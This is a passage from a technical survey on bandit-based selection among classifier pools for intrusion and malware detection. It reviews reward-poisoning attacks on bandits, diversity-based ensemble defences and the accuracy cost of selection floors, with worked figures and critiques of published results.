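The percentages leave out malware that the updated detector would have missed anyway, so they understate the damage. The forest's F1 fell from 38% without an attacker to 7.5% when altered apps entered retraining.

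Labels on attacked inputs can be valuable, but Herzog and colleagues used them to change the classifiers. A few labelled examples may teach a neural network to recognise many similar alterations, whereas a bandit leaves its classifiers unchanged and learns only whether one of them was right about one input. Herzog and colleagues' analyst also never made a mistake and reviewed about ten times the share that McFadden and colleagues' figures suggest.

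### Steering a bandit through its rewards

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun et al., 2018) studies an attacker who sees which arm the bandit chose and can change the reward before the bandit receives it. The attacker wants the bandit to choose one poor arm, the target, nearly every time. Whenever the bandit picks another arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's by a safety margin.

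The attacker seldom has to change a reward because a bandit seldom returns to an arm that looks bad. The total change to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For a version of UCB with five arms, a noise parameter of 0.5 and a margin of 0.5, the paper's theorem implies that the bandit chooses the attacker's target arm in all but about 505 of a million rounds.

Raising the target's own rewards would take far more manipulation, since the attacker would have to do it in almost every round. But when the bandit counts missing feedback as success, each unnoticed evasion raises the evaded classifier's reward, even if the attacker can't access the feedback.

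An attacker would need control of the system that records the analysts' verdicts to use the attack of Jun and colleagues on a classifier pool. An insider might have that control, but an outsider who only sends traffic would not. Changing the bandit algorithm offers little protection against an attacker who has it. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) describes an attack that steers any bandit algorithm without knowing which one it is. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends the threat to algorithms such as Exp3, which are designed for rewards set by an opponent. Exp3's guarantee still holds, but it covers regret measured in the rewards the algorithm receives, which the attacker has falsified.

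#### Adding results instead of changing them

An outsider is more like the attacker in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025), who can add fake records but cannot alter genuine ones, much as a fake customer can leave valid one-star reviews. Against UCB, the attacker waits until a rival to the target arm has a moderate number of results, then adds enough fake minimum rewards to push the rival's average safely below the target's. UCB then avoids the rival for a time that grows exponentially with the rival's number of results. The analysis also covers Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy.

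An attacker who sends traffic could do much the same to a classifier pool without faking any feedback. They could send harmless flows that the forest mistakes for attacks, which count as genuine failures for the forest once an analyst clears them. Sixteen such failures would put the tree ahead of the forest in the example above, and about 500 would put logistic regression ahead. The attacker cannot choose which classifier judges these flows, but this hardly matters if the forest judges 99% of them. Discounting also makes this attack easier, since five such failures in a row are enough with c = 0.01.

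An attacker can also corrupt the record the bandit starts with. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can add valid fake results only before the bandit starts work. By its formula, when there are five arms, the attacker needs about 94,000 fake results to make UCB choose an almost worthless arm for nearly all of a million rounds. Two-thirds of them give the target arm high rewards, and the rest give its rivals low ones. Apollon and Chen's system both take rewards from prepared data, so this attack could apply to them if an attacker got mislabelled flows into that data. However, the calculation assumes only a handful of genuine results per arm, and a classifier usually starts with thousands, which makes its average harder to shift.

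#### Tampering with the judge or the input

Some bandits get their rewards from a model. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) studies bandits that compare image generators using publicly available scoring models. The attacker knows the logged data and changes the scoring model's weights before the bandit runs. If the model is linear, each choice the attacker wants to force becomes a linear condition on the weights, and a standard solver finds the smallest change that meets all the conditions. The change needed shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input features. Targeted changes succeeded almost every time, while random ones did not work. A classifier pool is vulnerable to this attack only if a model, rather than an analyst, decides which labels were right, and the attacker can tamper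 with that model.

Selectors that use the input to choose a classifier have a weakness that is easier to exploit. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) describes an attacker who has no access to rewards. The attacker observes inputs and the arms chosen for them, trains a copy of the selector, and uses it to find small input changes that lead to a bad choice. Intruders can alter their own flows in this way, but they would first have to infer which classifier answered, perhaps from response times.

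### Can the system notice or tolerate false rewards?

*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) shows that a simple test catches most published reward attacks. After each result, the test calculates an error interval around the arm's average reward. If the intervals so far have no point in common, the arm's rewards have probably changed, and the test reports an attack. The paper also presents a stealthy attack that stays within these intervals. Against UCB1 and epsilon-greedy, it works only if the first reward from the first arm is not too far above the true average of the arm the attacker wants chosen.

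These results carry over poorly to classifiers with rewards of 0 and 1. With five arms and a 5% limit on false alarms, the first reward would have to exceed the target's average by more than 1.70 to rule out a stealthy attack, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. But the stealthy attack works only with rewards far below zero, which any check for valid values would reject.

The margins are also too wide for classifiers that are nearly always right. For the forest with 9,996 successes and 4 failures, the test would not detect a change until about 740 failures in a row, but 504 are enough to put logistic regression ahead. Any change it did detect could just as well be due to a real evasion attack that had started to defeat the forest.

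Other researchers have built bandits that tolerate some false rewards. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, measure the corruption C by adding up, over all rounds, the largest change that the attacker makes to any arm's reward. Their attacker knows the probability that the bandit will choose each arm but has to change the rewards before the bandit draws one. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* assumes an attacker who acts after the draw, which is why it can rule out the protection that Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme offer.

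The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues runs several copies of a simple learner that tries all arms in turn and drops those that do clearly worse. Some copies get few rounds, so they learn slowly but also receive little of the corruption. When a slow copy drops an arm, the faster copies have to drop it too. The algorithm does not need the total amount of corruption, C, as an input, and its regret grows in proportion to C. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that any algorithm with logarithmic regret on clean data must have regret that grows roughly this fast with C.

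For a pool of accurate classifiers, the guarantee is too loose to be useful. With five classifiers, a million flows and 500 flipped rewards, the bound allows about 800,000 extra errors from logistic regression alone, even before applying its unstated constant. Using logistic regression for every flow would cause only 48,000 extra errors. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improves the bound, again without requiring the amount of corruption, C, to be known. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends the approach to ranked lists.

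A better bound would still leave two problems. If silence counts as success, every unnoticed evasion gives the bandit a false reward of 1, so C grows with each one. If the labels are true, a sudden run of failures should make the bandit switch classifiers, but an algorithm built to tolerate corruption has to treat a short run as possibly false. The more false failures it can tolerate, the longer it keeps using a classifier that an attacker has beaten.

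## What have other defences based on diversity achieved?

Other defences based on diversity prepare their variety in advance, so they do not need live feedback. Some train the members of a voting ensemble to make different mistakes, some draw a random group of classifiers for each input, and some learn from prepared attacks which defence suits which input. Their tests show what diversity can achieve when a defence does not rely on live feedback.

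### Ensembles trained to differ

Networks that learn from the same data tend to share weaknesses, but a designer can change the training to discourage this. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained three small image networks together and averaged their outputs. Their training method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), penalises networks for considering the same wrong answers likely:

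1. Take each network's output for an image of a dog and remove the probability of "dog".
2. Scale each remaining list of probabilities to length 1 and treat it as a vector.
3. Calculate the squared volume that the vectors span. It is 1 if they are all at right angles and 0 if any two are identical.
4. Reward a large volume during training, and also reward an averaged output that is less certain (one with higher entropy).

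Suppose one network gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "car", "frog" and "ship" 0.1 each. If a second network divides its remaining 0.3 among "plane", "truck" and "cat", the two vectors of wrong-answer probabilities are at right angles and the volume is 1. If it instead gives 0.1 to each of the same three wrong answers as the first, the volume is 0. The hope is that an attack that pushes one network towards "cat" will have less effect on a network that gives "frog" a higher probability than "cat".

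ADP cannot work for a detector with only two labels. With just one wrong label, each network's list contains a single number, which scaling always turns into 1. The networks' vectors are therefore always identical, so the volume is always 0. A detector that also names the type of attack could use ADP, as long as it has at least as many wrong labels as networks.

On CIFAR-10, ADP raised accuracy under projected gradient descent from 23.4% to 48.4%, while accuracy on clean images stayed about the same. Rewarding entropy without the volume term achieved most of this gain, raising accuracy to 43.2%. Pang and colleagues note that the entropy term also increases diversity, but show that it resembles label smoothing, a common way of making a network less confident. Some of the gain may therefore be obfuscation.

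The attack also took only ten steps, each a tenth of the maximum change, from a random point within the allowed range. Together, these steps can move a pixel by at most the maximum change, but the most damaging value may be up to twice that far from the starting point. A version that started from the original image did more damage to the ordinary ensemble, leaving it 18.5% accurate, which suggests that ten steps were too few.

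Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences, including ADP, with adaptive attacks in 2020. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that ADP's designers had not tried an adaptive black-box attack. This would test their idea directly, because examples built on the attacker's own model should fail against ADP if it stops transfer.

#### Teaching each network to resist what fools the others

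Two diversity methods did little to stop attacks from transferring between networks in the ensembles of three that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested in *DVERGE*. With ADP, 60% to 70% of the examples that fooled one network also fooled another. With an earlier method that made the networks' gradients point in different directions, the rate between two of the three networks was over 80%.

DVERGE works on the weaknesses themselves:

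1. Take two training images, such as a cat and a ship.
2. Change the ship slightly until a hidden layer of one network responds to it much as it does to the cat. A person still sees a ship.
3. Train each of the other networks to label the changed image "ship".
4. Do the same for every network in turn, and repeat with new images.

Each network learns to resist changes that fool the others but never trains on changes that fool itself. It can therefore keep using fragile patterns that help it classify clean images, as long as the other networks rely on different ones.

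DVERGE reduced transfer between members to 3–6%. If a selector used the three networks equally often, an attack that always fooled its target would succeed about 36% of the time, compared with about 77% for the ADP networks. Yang and colleagues averaged the networks' outputs rather than testing a selector, and attacked the ensemble with examples built on other, ordinarily trained ensembles. They made 30 altered versions of each image and counted the image as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 correctly. DVERGE did better than ADP and the gradient method in this test, and adding more networks improved its results further.

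DVERGE also did better than the other ensemble methods against white-box attacks on the whole ensemble, but Yang and colleagues describe its robustness as "still quite low". Such attacks can succeed even when the transfer rate is low, because that rate counts only the cases where another network picks the wrong label. Suppose there are two labels, and an input makes one network give the wrong label a probability of 1.0 while the other two give it 0.3 each. Those two are still right, so the attack has not transferred. But the average probability is 0.53, so the ensemble gets the input wrong.

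A majority vote would still classify that example correctly, but an attacker can also search for a change that fools several networks at once, as Dbouk and Shanbhag's ARC does.

DVERGE would need adapting for a pool of different classifier types, because it builds its training images from the hidden layers of neural networks, and a random forest has no hidden layers. The forest could learn from examples that fool the networks, but the networks could not learn from the forest in the same way.

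#### Models the attacker does not expect

*Omni* (Shu, Xia and colleagues, 2020) builds an ensemble for security data. It searches a very large number of network settings and assumes that the attacker will target the most accurate network it finds. The ensemble leaves that network out and uses others that are nearly as accurate but have very different settings. An evolutionary search sets the weight of each member's vote.

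Shu and colleagues call *Omni* promising after testing it with five attacks on five security datasets, including CIC-IDS-2017, but they limit the claim to non-adaptive attackers. An attacker who knows the scheme would have no reason to target a network that the system does not use. Networks with different settings may also still share weaknesses. Shu and colleagues cite a finding by He and others that an adaptive attacker could beat an ensemble of weak defences with only small changes to the input.

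### Drawing a random group for each input

*HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, 2025) combines random selection with voting. It trains ten neural networks, draws four for each input and uses their most common label, breaking ties at random. In the white-box tests, the attacker knows all ten networks but builds each adversarial example against only four. In the transfer test, the attacker knows only what kinds of network are in the pool and attacks four substitutes.

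The table shows accuracy on KDD, an old collection of network connections, and on tweets labelled positive, neutral or negative. The JSMA attack changes the most influential features, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools a network.

| Attack | KDD, one fixed network | KDD, one random network | KDD, vote of four | Tweets, vote of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 66.1% |
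| Fast gradient sign | 41.4% | 57.4% | 96.4% | 22.2% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 18.4% | 54.7% | 99.3% | 21.0% |
| JSMA | 6.9% | 35.9% | 59.1% | 47.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 11.8% | 80.0% | 97.2% | 35.5% |
| Transfer | 19.6% | 43.1% | 99.8% | 34.5% |

Voting helped far less on the tweets. Both gradient sign attacks pushed the system's accuracy below the one third or so that random guessing would achieve with three labels. Tahayori and colleagues explain that examples built for a few of the text networks fooled most of the others.

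The KDD results look much better, but some of them cannot all be correct if both random systems were tested on the same altered inputs. If one random network is right 43.1% of the time, an average of 4.3 of the ten networks are right about each input. Even if the wrong networks never agreed with each other, a vote of four random networks could be right at most about 69% of the time, but the table reports 99.8%. The results for the two gradient sign attacks also exceed the equivalent limits. The two tests may have used different altered inputs, or the test of one random network may have drawn that network once for the whole run. The two random systems also have identical accuracy, F1 and recall on clean data in all four collections, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

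Voting can make a detector more or less accurate than a single random network, depending on how many networks the attack fools. Suppose a detector with two labels has ten networks, and an attack fools exactly the four it targets. One random network is wrong 40% of the time. A random group of four contains at least three fooled networks in 25 of the 210 possible draws, and ties with exactly two in another 90. If ties are broken at random, the vote is wrong a third of the time, only slightly better than the single draw. If the attack fools seven networks, the vote is wrong 82% of the time and the single draw 70%, so an attacker who knows all ten networks has a strong reason to target more than four.

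#### Groups that see different features

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) describes RESSAP, a system whose classifiers differ in the features they use. RESSAP ranks features by how much a starting classifier relies on them and by how little small random changes to them affect its accuracy. It then trains ten classifiers on different numbers of top-ranked features, with noise added to their training data. For each input, it averages the answers of a random third of the classifiers.

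The test used 600 artificial data points with ten features. The attacker saw only the labels and probed for the boundary along chosen directions.

| System | Accuracy on clean data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original support vector machine | 94.2% | 100% |
| RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.5% |
| RESSAP without random selection | 96.5% | 35.6% |
| RESSAP without noise in training | 97.2% | 36.8% |
| RESSAP without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |

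Random selection accounted for only 3.1 points of the 67.5-point fall in attack success, but it had more effect on the number of queries needed. The full system took more queries to evade than the original classifier in 78% of cases, compared with 66% without random selection. This is consistent with the earlier point that randomness mainly makes probing harder. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues do not test an attacker who repeats queries to average out the random draws, and they acknowledge that artificial data may not reflect real use.

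RESSAP's method of choosing features also limits how much its classifiers differ. Half of them take their features from the top of the same ranking, so every classifier in that half uses the feature ranked first. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection* (2024) describes a similar system in which each classifier uses all the features of the one before it and one more. The feature chosen first therefore appears in every classifier, and an attacker who can change it can influence any group that the system draws. The paper reports better robustness on spam, malware and handwritten digits, but also cites research showing that ensembles of support vector machines can be easier to evade than a single one.

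### Learning which defence suits which input

Random selection makes no attempt to find the right classifier for an input. *DYNAMITE* and its successor *SAGE* do, using a second classifier trained in advance. Their pools contain different defences for a neural network, such as several kinds of adversarial training and filters that simplify the input. *SAGE* prepares its selector as follows:

1. Attack a set of flows with nine methods at four strengths.
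2. Run ten defences on the flows altered at one of those strengths.
3. Label each altered flow with the defence that did best.
4. Train a tree-based model to predict that label from the flow's features.

The other three strengths are used for testing. The selector does not need feedback from live traffic, but its designers have to guess which attacks it will face.

*SAGE* compares its selector with an oracle that always picks the defence that turns out best. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, over the nine attacks. The last column shows how much of the gap between the best single defence and the oracle *SAGE* closed.

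| Collection | Random defence | Best single defence | SAGE | Oracle | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 64.2% | 76.2% | 85.0% | 93.4% | 51% |
| WUSTL-IIoT | 43.3% | 59.5% | 61.4% | 83.3% | 8% |
| X-IIoTID | 59.8% | 80.3% | 84.9% | 95.9% | 29% |
| Edge-IIoTset | 69.2% | 79.7% | 82.6% | 86.5% | 44% |

*SAGE* reports in its abstract that its system comes within 3.8% of the oracle. That figure is for Edge-IIoTset, the best result across four datasets, and the best single defence there was only 6.8 points behind the oracle. On the other three datasets, the system was between 8 and 22 points behind. In *DYNAMITE*'s tests, the gap was 1.7 points on UNSW-NB15 and 8.5 on WUSTL-IIoT, but its oracle was easier to match because it chose one defence for a whole set of altered flows at a time.

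An oracle that chooses a classifier separately for each input also overstates the possible gain. If ten classifiers each chose their answers by coin toss, then for about 99.9% of inputs at least one would be right, and the oracle would always pick it. No real selector could do better than 50%, because the input would give no clue about which classifier was right.

The more useful comparison is with the best single defence, which on UNSW-NB15 and WUSTL-IIoT was an adversarially trained network. *SAGE* beat it by 8.8 and 1.9 points respectively. Picking a defence at random did worse than the best single one in every case, by 10 to 20 points. Choosing well can therefore help, at least against these attacks, but spreading inputs evenly over defences of unequal quality makes performance much worse than using the best one alone.

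*SAGE* also reports an average improvement of 201% over the best single defence, but almost all of it comes from one attack on WUSTL-IIoT. Under that attack, DeepFool, the single defence scored 2.1% and *SAGE* scored 40.5%, an increase of 1,800%. *SAGE* did worse than the single defence under five of the other eight attacks on that dataset. Choosing among defences also cannot help when they all fail. Under DeepFool on Edge-IIoTset, the oracle scored only 10.4%.

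#### Attacks missing from the training data

The selector works better against a familiar attack at a new strength than against a new kind of attack. When *SAGE* was trained without CaFA, an attack designed for tabular data, its score against CaFA on Edge-IIoTset fell from 70.5% to 31.1%, compared with 30.0% for a network with no defence. When the training also left out DeepFool, the score against DeepFool on WUSTL-IIoT fell to 1.0%, compared with 1.4% for the undefended network.

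*SAGE* emphasises that the average score over all nine attacks fell by only 1.2 to 5.5 points when three of them were left out of training. That average includes the six attacks that the selector had seen. An intruder can use one that the selector has not seen, so the score against that attack matters more.

A bandit could in principle do better here by detecting that the classifier it usually selects had started to fail, but only if it received correct labels for the altered flows.

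#### Weighing models by their record on similar inputs

InfoLab-SKKU's *VisionDES* (2026) takes a different approach to images. For each new image it finds the seven most similar ones in a set with known labels, and checks which models got those right. It also compares each model's internal response to the new image with its response to the seven neighbours. If an attack has distorted that response, the similarity falls and the model gets less weight:

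weight = α · accuracy on neighbours + (1 − α) · similarity.

The system sets α separately for each image. In one example, an attack reduced a model's similarity from 0.85 to 0.06. If the model had labelled six of the seven neighbours correctly and α was 0.5, its weight would have fallen from 0.85 to 0.46, leaving it with about half its influence on the result.

*VisionDES* was 51.7% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when five of six models were attacked with projected gradient descent. Under the same attack, a majority vote was 37.1% accurate and averaging the outputs was 26.2% accurate. *VisionDES* took about 71 milliseconds per image, roughly twice as long as the simpler methods.

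InfoLab-SKKU describes attacks on the models but none on the weighting. An attacker who knew the weighting formula could look for a change that fools a model while keeping the model's internal response close to the one the neighbours produce, or a change that makes the system retrieve unhelpful neighbours. The separate network that finds the neighbours is fairly stable under attacks aimed at the other models, but this does not show how stable it would be under a direct attack.

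*Dynamic ensemble selection based on Deep Neural Network Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) uses a simpler rule. Ten networks each estimate how uncertain they are, and the least uncertain one labels the image. Training includes adversarial examples so that the networks learn to be uncertain about them. The risk is that an attacker can change the label by making just one network wrong and more certain than the other nine, whereas fooling a vote would require several to fail.

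### Disagreement as an alarm

Disagreement within a pool of classifiers can also indicate that somebody has altered an input. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, use this in an intrusion detector with six classifiers, including tree models, logistic regression and a neural network. They measure disagreement by how much the six probabilities for each class vary, and combine it with how uncertain the average prediction is and how unusual the network flow is compared with benign training traffic.

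Disagreement is highest when an attack fools about half of the pool. If three classifiers give "malicious" a probability of 0.95 and the other three give it 0.05, the variance is about 0.20. If the attack fools all six, they agree again and the variance drops to zero. The alarm therefore misses the attacks that transfer best, which are also the most dangerous to a vote or a selector.

AMDS accepts an input without further checks if the classifiers are confident and their disagreement is below 0.15. The paper's formula for disagreement averages the variance over seven classes, so six classifiers cannot produce a value above about 0.12. Disagreement is therefore always below the threshold, and AMDS accepts any input that the classifiers label confidently, even if the label is wrong.

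On CSE-CIC-IDS-2018, AMDS averaged 84.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary vote and 80.3% for an adversarially trained ensemble. Nearly all of the gain over the ordinary vote came from an attack that adds random noise to every feature, where accuracy rose from 54.5% to 83.8%. Under gradient-based attacks, AMDS was slightly less accurate than the ordinary vote, at 91.0% compared with 92.5%. On UNSW-NB15, AMDS made no real difference, with 52.7% compared with 52.9%.

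The alarm seems weak. None of its three signals was much better than chance (an AUC of 0.5) on its own, with AUCs between 0.138 and 0.549. Olukola and Rahimi report an AUC of 0.943 for the full method against the fast gradient sign method. But they set the alarm to go off for 10% of clean flows, and in a later test it went off for only 2.4% of altered ones, which would make it less likely to flag an altered flow than a clean one. An alarm with those two rates could have an AUC of at most about 0.90, so the 0.943 cannot describe the same alarm.

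They also tried two adaptive attacks that aimed to fool the classifiers while keeping the suspicion score low. The stronger one succeeded 4.2% of the time. That low rate is poor evidence of robustness, because neither attack lowered the suspicion score at all, and the ordinary vote, without the defence, was still 95.8% accurate under the stronger one. Olukola and Rahimi warn that a more sophisticated attacker might get past the defence.

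### What holds against fixed and adaptive attacks

These defences faced very different attackers, so their scores are not comparable.

| Defence | What the attacker aimed at | Did the attack plan for the way answers are combined or chosen? |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | The averaged ensemble | Yes, but the original attack was too short |
| DVERGE | The averaged ensemble, and substitutes for it | Yes, in the white-box test |
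| HybridMTD | Four of the ten networks | Partly |
| RESSAP | The live system, through its labels | No |
| DYNAMITE and SAGE | No attack on the selector | No |
| VisionDES | Some or all of the models | Not for the weighting |
| AMDS | The whole system | Yes, but the attack was ineffective |

Diversity often helps against fixed attacks. DVERGE greatly reduced the transfer of adversarial examples, and *SAGE* improved on the best single defence in all four collections. These gains are useful against attackers who reuse standard tools or build examples on one model of their own.

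Defences based on diversity have achieved much less against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues broke ADP, and DVERGE's robustness was low when the attacker could target the whole ensemble. No strong adaptive test has yet shown whether the newer random and learned selectors are robust or whether the attacks used against them were badly targeted.

Yang and colleagues also combined DVERGE with adversarial training. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination was more accurate on clean images and resisted transferred attacks better, but it was less robust to white-box attacks that made larger changes. They attribute the lower robustness to the ensemble's limited capacity, because learning varied but fragile patterns leaves less capacity for patterns that an attacker cannot easily change.

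## How can selection be kept spread out, and what does that cost?

A bandit that maximises accuracy on Apollon's pool would send about 99% of inputs to the random forest. To prevent this, the owner can force the bandit to spread its choices, reward it for something other than accuracy, replace it with a fixed share of inputs for each classifier, or change the pool. Most of these changes reduce accuracy on ordinary traffic, and a wider spread does not always stop more attacks.

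### A minimum share for each classifier

The most direct remedy is a floor, meaning a minimum probability ℓ with which the selector must pick each classifier. Hadiji, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Diversity-Preserving K-Armed Bandits, Revisited*, studied floors for uses such as online advertising, where a site wants to keep showing all its offers. With a floor, their algorithm does the following for every input:

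1. Calculate UCB1's total for each arm (its average plus the bonus for uncertainty).
2. Give every arm the probability ℓ, and give all the remaining probability to the arm with the highest total.
3. Draw an arm with these probabilities and record its reward.

With five classifiers and a minimum selection probability of 10% for each, the favourite classifies 60% of inputs on average and the others 10% each. An attacker who can reconstruct the record can work out which classifier is the favourite, but can't know which one will classify the next input.

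Hadiji and colleagues measure regret against the best probabilities that the floor allows, and prove that it stays below a fixed limit however long the algorithm runs. The floor keeps producing results for every arm, so the algorithm needs little extra exploration. In a security system, the floor would also keep the records of rarely used classifiers up to date, if true labels arrive. But the limit is too loose to be useful for very accurate classifiers. For Apollon's pool with 10% floors, it is about 3.5 million errors, whereas favouring the decision tree over the forest throughout would add only 800 errors in a million inputs.

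Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, guarantee the number of inputs each arm judges instead of its probability of being chosen. After t inputs, for any t, an arm with a guaranteed share r must have judged at least r · t of them, rounded down. If any arm has fallen behind by more than a set tolerance, the arm furthest behind judges the next input. Otherwise an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses the arm, and the guarantee holds for any such algorithm.

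Exact quotas can make a defence predictable. If four classifiers each have a quota of 10% and the bandit otherwise picks the forest, each of the four answers about one in every ten inputs, at regular intervals. An attacker who can count the inputs could wait for a weak classifier's turn. Choosing classifiers at random avoids this, but then each classifier gets its share only on average.

### The cost on Apollon's pool

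A floor guarantees each classifier a minimum share of the inputs. Each classifier then adds errors at a rate equal to its guaranteed share times the gap between its accuracy and that of the best classifier. Patil and colleagues point out that ordinary regret can therefore grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

The table applies this to the accuracies that Paya and colleagues measured on CIC-IDS-2017, for a system that handles a million inputs a day.

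| Rule | Accuracy | Wrong labels a day | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest alone | 99.96% | 400 | 71% |
| Naive Bayes left out, 10% for each of the other three weaker classifiers | 99.2% | 7,660 | 12% |
| 10% for each of the four weaker classifiers | 95.9% | 40,680 | 2% |

Paya and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates, so the last column rests on the assumptions that 1,000 of the million inputs are malicious, that the system catches them all, and that accuracy is the same as in the tests. Every error is then a false alarm. Even if the system missed every malicious input, 39,680 of the 40,680 errors would still be false alarms. That is far more than the 80 or so manual reviews a day in the estimate that McFadden and colleagues cite.

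Naive Bayes alone causes 33,060 of the errors in the last row. In return, the floors reduce the success rate of an attack that always fools the forest but no other classifier from about 99% to 60%. Without naive Bayes, the rate is 70%.

Floors also make weak classifiers easier to exploit. An attacker who can fool only naive Bayes would need about ten tries with a 10% floor, compared with more than 100,000 without one.

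An owner who tolerates only 1,000 extra errors per million inputs could set selection floors of about 1.4% each for the tree, the neural network and logistic regression. The forest would still answer 96% of inputs, so the floors would barely affect the attacker.

Hadiji and colleagues' framework also lets the owner set limits for groups of arms. Suppose the forest and the tree together may answer at most 80% of inputs. The most accurate mixture then gives 80% to the forest and 20% to the neural network, which adds 4,600 errors per million inputs. The three separate 10% floors also leave 80% to the two tree-based models, but they add 7,260 errors. With the group limit, however, logistic regression would rarely get any inputs.

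Spreading choices lowers accuracy less when the members are about equally accurate. In the tests of *SAGE*, choosing uniformly among ten defences gave F1 scores on clean traffic between 5.7 points below and 3.9 points above those of the best single defence. That defence counted as the best because of its results under attack, where uniform choice did much worse.

### Exploration built into the algorithm

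Exp3 already selects each classifier with a probability of at least γ / K, which is 2% for K = 5 classifiers and γ = 0.1. If four of the classifiers in Apollon's pool stay at that minimum and the random forest is selected the other 92% of the time, the system makes about 8,500 errors per million classifications. Raising the minimum to 10% would require γ = 0.5.

Exp3's regret bound relies on a low γ, about 0.002 for a million inputs, which guarantees each classifier only 0.04% of the choices. An owner who wants selection to stay spread out therefore has to set γ higher and accept a weaker regret bound.

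Another method is to add a bonus for entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is zero when one classifier has the whole share and highest when all shares are equal. The selector then maximises

expected accuracy + τ · entropy,

where τ sets the weight of the bonus. The best shares are proportional to exp(accuracy / τ).

With τ = 0.01, the forest gets 51% of the choices, the tree 43%, the neural network 5%, logistic regression 0.4% and naive Bayes almost none. This causes only about 2,500 errors in a million, because the bonus mostly moves choices to the tree, which is nearly as accurate as the forest. But the tree is also the most likely to share the forest's weaknesses.

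### Rewards that count attacks

Instead of forcing the bandit to use less accurate classifiers, the owner can reward it for robustness. One such reward is

(1 − α) · accuracy on clean inputs + α · detection rate on attacked inputs,

where α sets the importance of attacks. The owner can run simulated attacks on the classifiers in the background. The true labels are known, so this part of the reward does not depend on analysts.

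In Rathbun and colleagues' pool of image defences, a bandit rewarded for accuracy on clean images would choose the defence that scored highest on them, at 98.4%, even though its accuracy fell to 3.4% under the strongest attack against it. The most robust defence was 52% accurate under attack but only 81.9% accurate on clean images.

The choice of simulated attack can change which classifier ranks first. The next table uses α = 0.5 and results from Paya and colleagues, who targeted one classifier with each attack.

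| Classifier | Score if the owner simulates ZOO | Score if the owner simulates HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.773 | 0.500 |
| Decision tree | 0.788 | 0.504 |
| Neural network | 0.751 | 0.488 |
| Logistic regression | 0.497 | 0.566 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.610 | 0.335 |

Logistic regression ranks last with ZOO and first with HopSkipJump. If the owner simulated the GAN attack, which evaded every classifier completely, the classifiers would differ only in clean accuracy and the forest would again rank first. An attack that the owner does not simulate has no effect on the scores.

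*StratDef* scores its malware detectors in a similar way, at several attack intensities. It adds accuracy, F1 and AUC and subtracts the false-alarm and missed-malware rates. However, it uses the same sets of altered programs to develop and test the strategies, so the results apply to a defender who anticipated the attacks correctly.

Changing the reward does not by itself stop the bandit from concentrating on one classifier. A bandit given the scores in the HopSkipJump column would settle on logistic regression just as firmly as it now settles on the forest. To keep several classifiers in use, the owner would have to combine the new reward with either a minimum selection probability for each classifier or an algorithm such as Exp3.

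### Fixed shares from a transfer table

The owner can also calculate the shares in advance by linear programming, as Rathbun and colleagues did. The calculation looks for shares s that make the worst attack as weak as possible:

minimise v, subject to Σᵢ sᵢ · M(a, i) ≤ v for every attack a,

where M(a, i) is the success rate of attack a against classifier i, and the shares are non-negative and add up to 1.

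In the invented transfer table from the section on transfer, the best split is to select the forest 62% of the time, the neural network 1% and logistic regression 37%. All three attacks then succeed about 66.5% of the time. The strongest attack succeeds 73% of the time if the shares are equal, and 90% of the time if the defender uses only the neural network, which is the best single classifier.

The best mixture almost never uses the neural network, although the network is the best choice if the owner can use only one classifier. The mixture protects better than equal shares, even though its effective number of classifiers is 1.9 rather than 3. If these classifiers had the clean accuracies of their counterparts in Apollon's pool, the mixture would make about 18,400 errors per million ordinary inputs. An owner who finds that too many can include clean accuracy in the calculation, as MTDeep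 does.

Fixed shares need no live feedback, so nobody can shift them by sending traffic or falsifying rewards, but they also cannot respond when a new attack appears. The owner must remeasure the table whenever the classifiers change, and the guarantee covers only the attacks in it.

*StratDef* compares shares calculated in this way with two simpler rules. One ranks the models by score, starting from 1 for the worst, and makes each model's share proportional to its rank, so five models get 33%, 27%, 20%, 13% and 7%, from best to worst. The other gives every model an equal share. Against the strongest attacker, the game used at most 30% of the available models. The rank rule did almost as well as the game while keeping every model in use. Equal shares did worse than both.

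A ranking does not reflect the size of the gaps between models. If the owner ranked Apollon's classifiers by clean accuracy, naive Bayes would get 7% of inputs and the system would make about 33,800 errors per million inputs.

### A better pool

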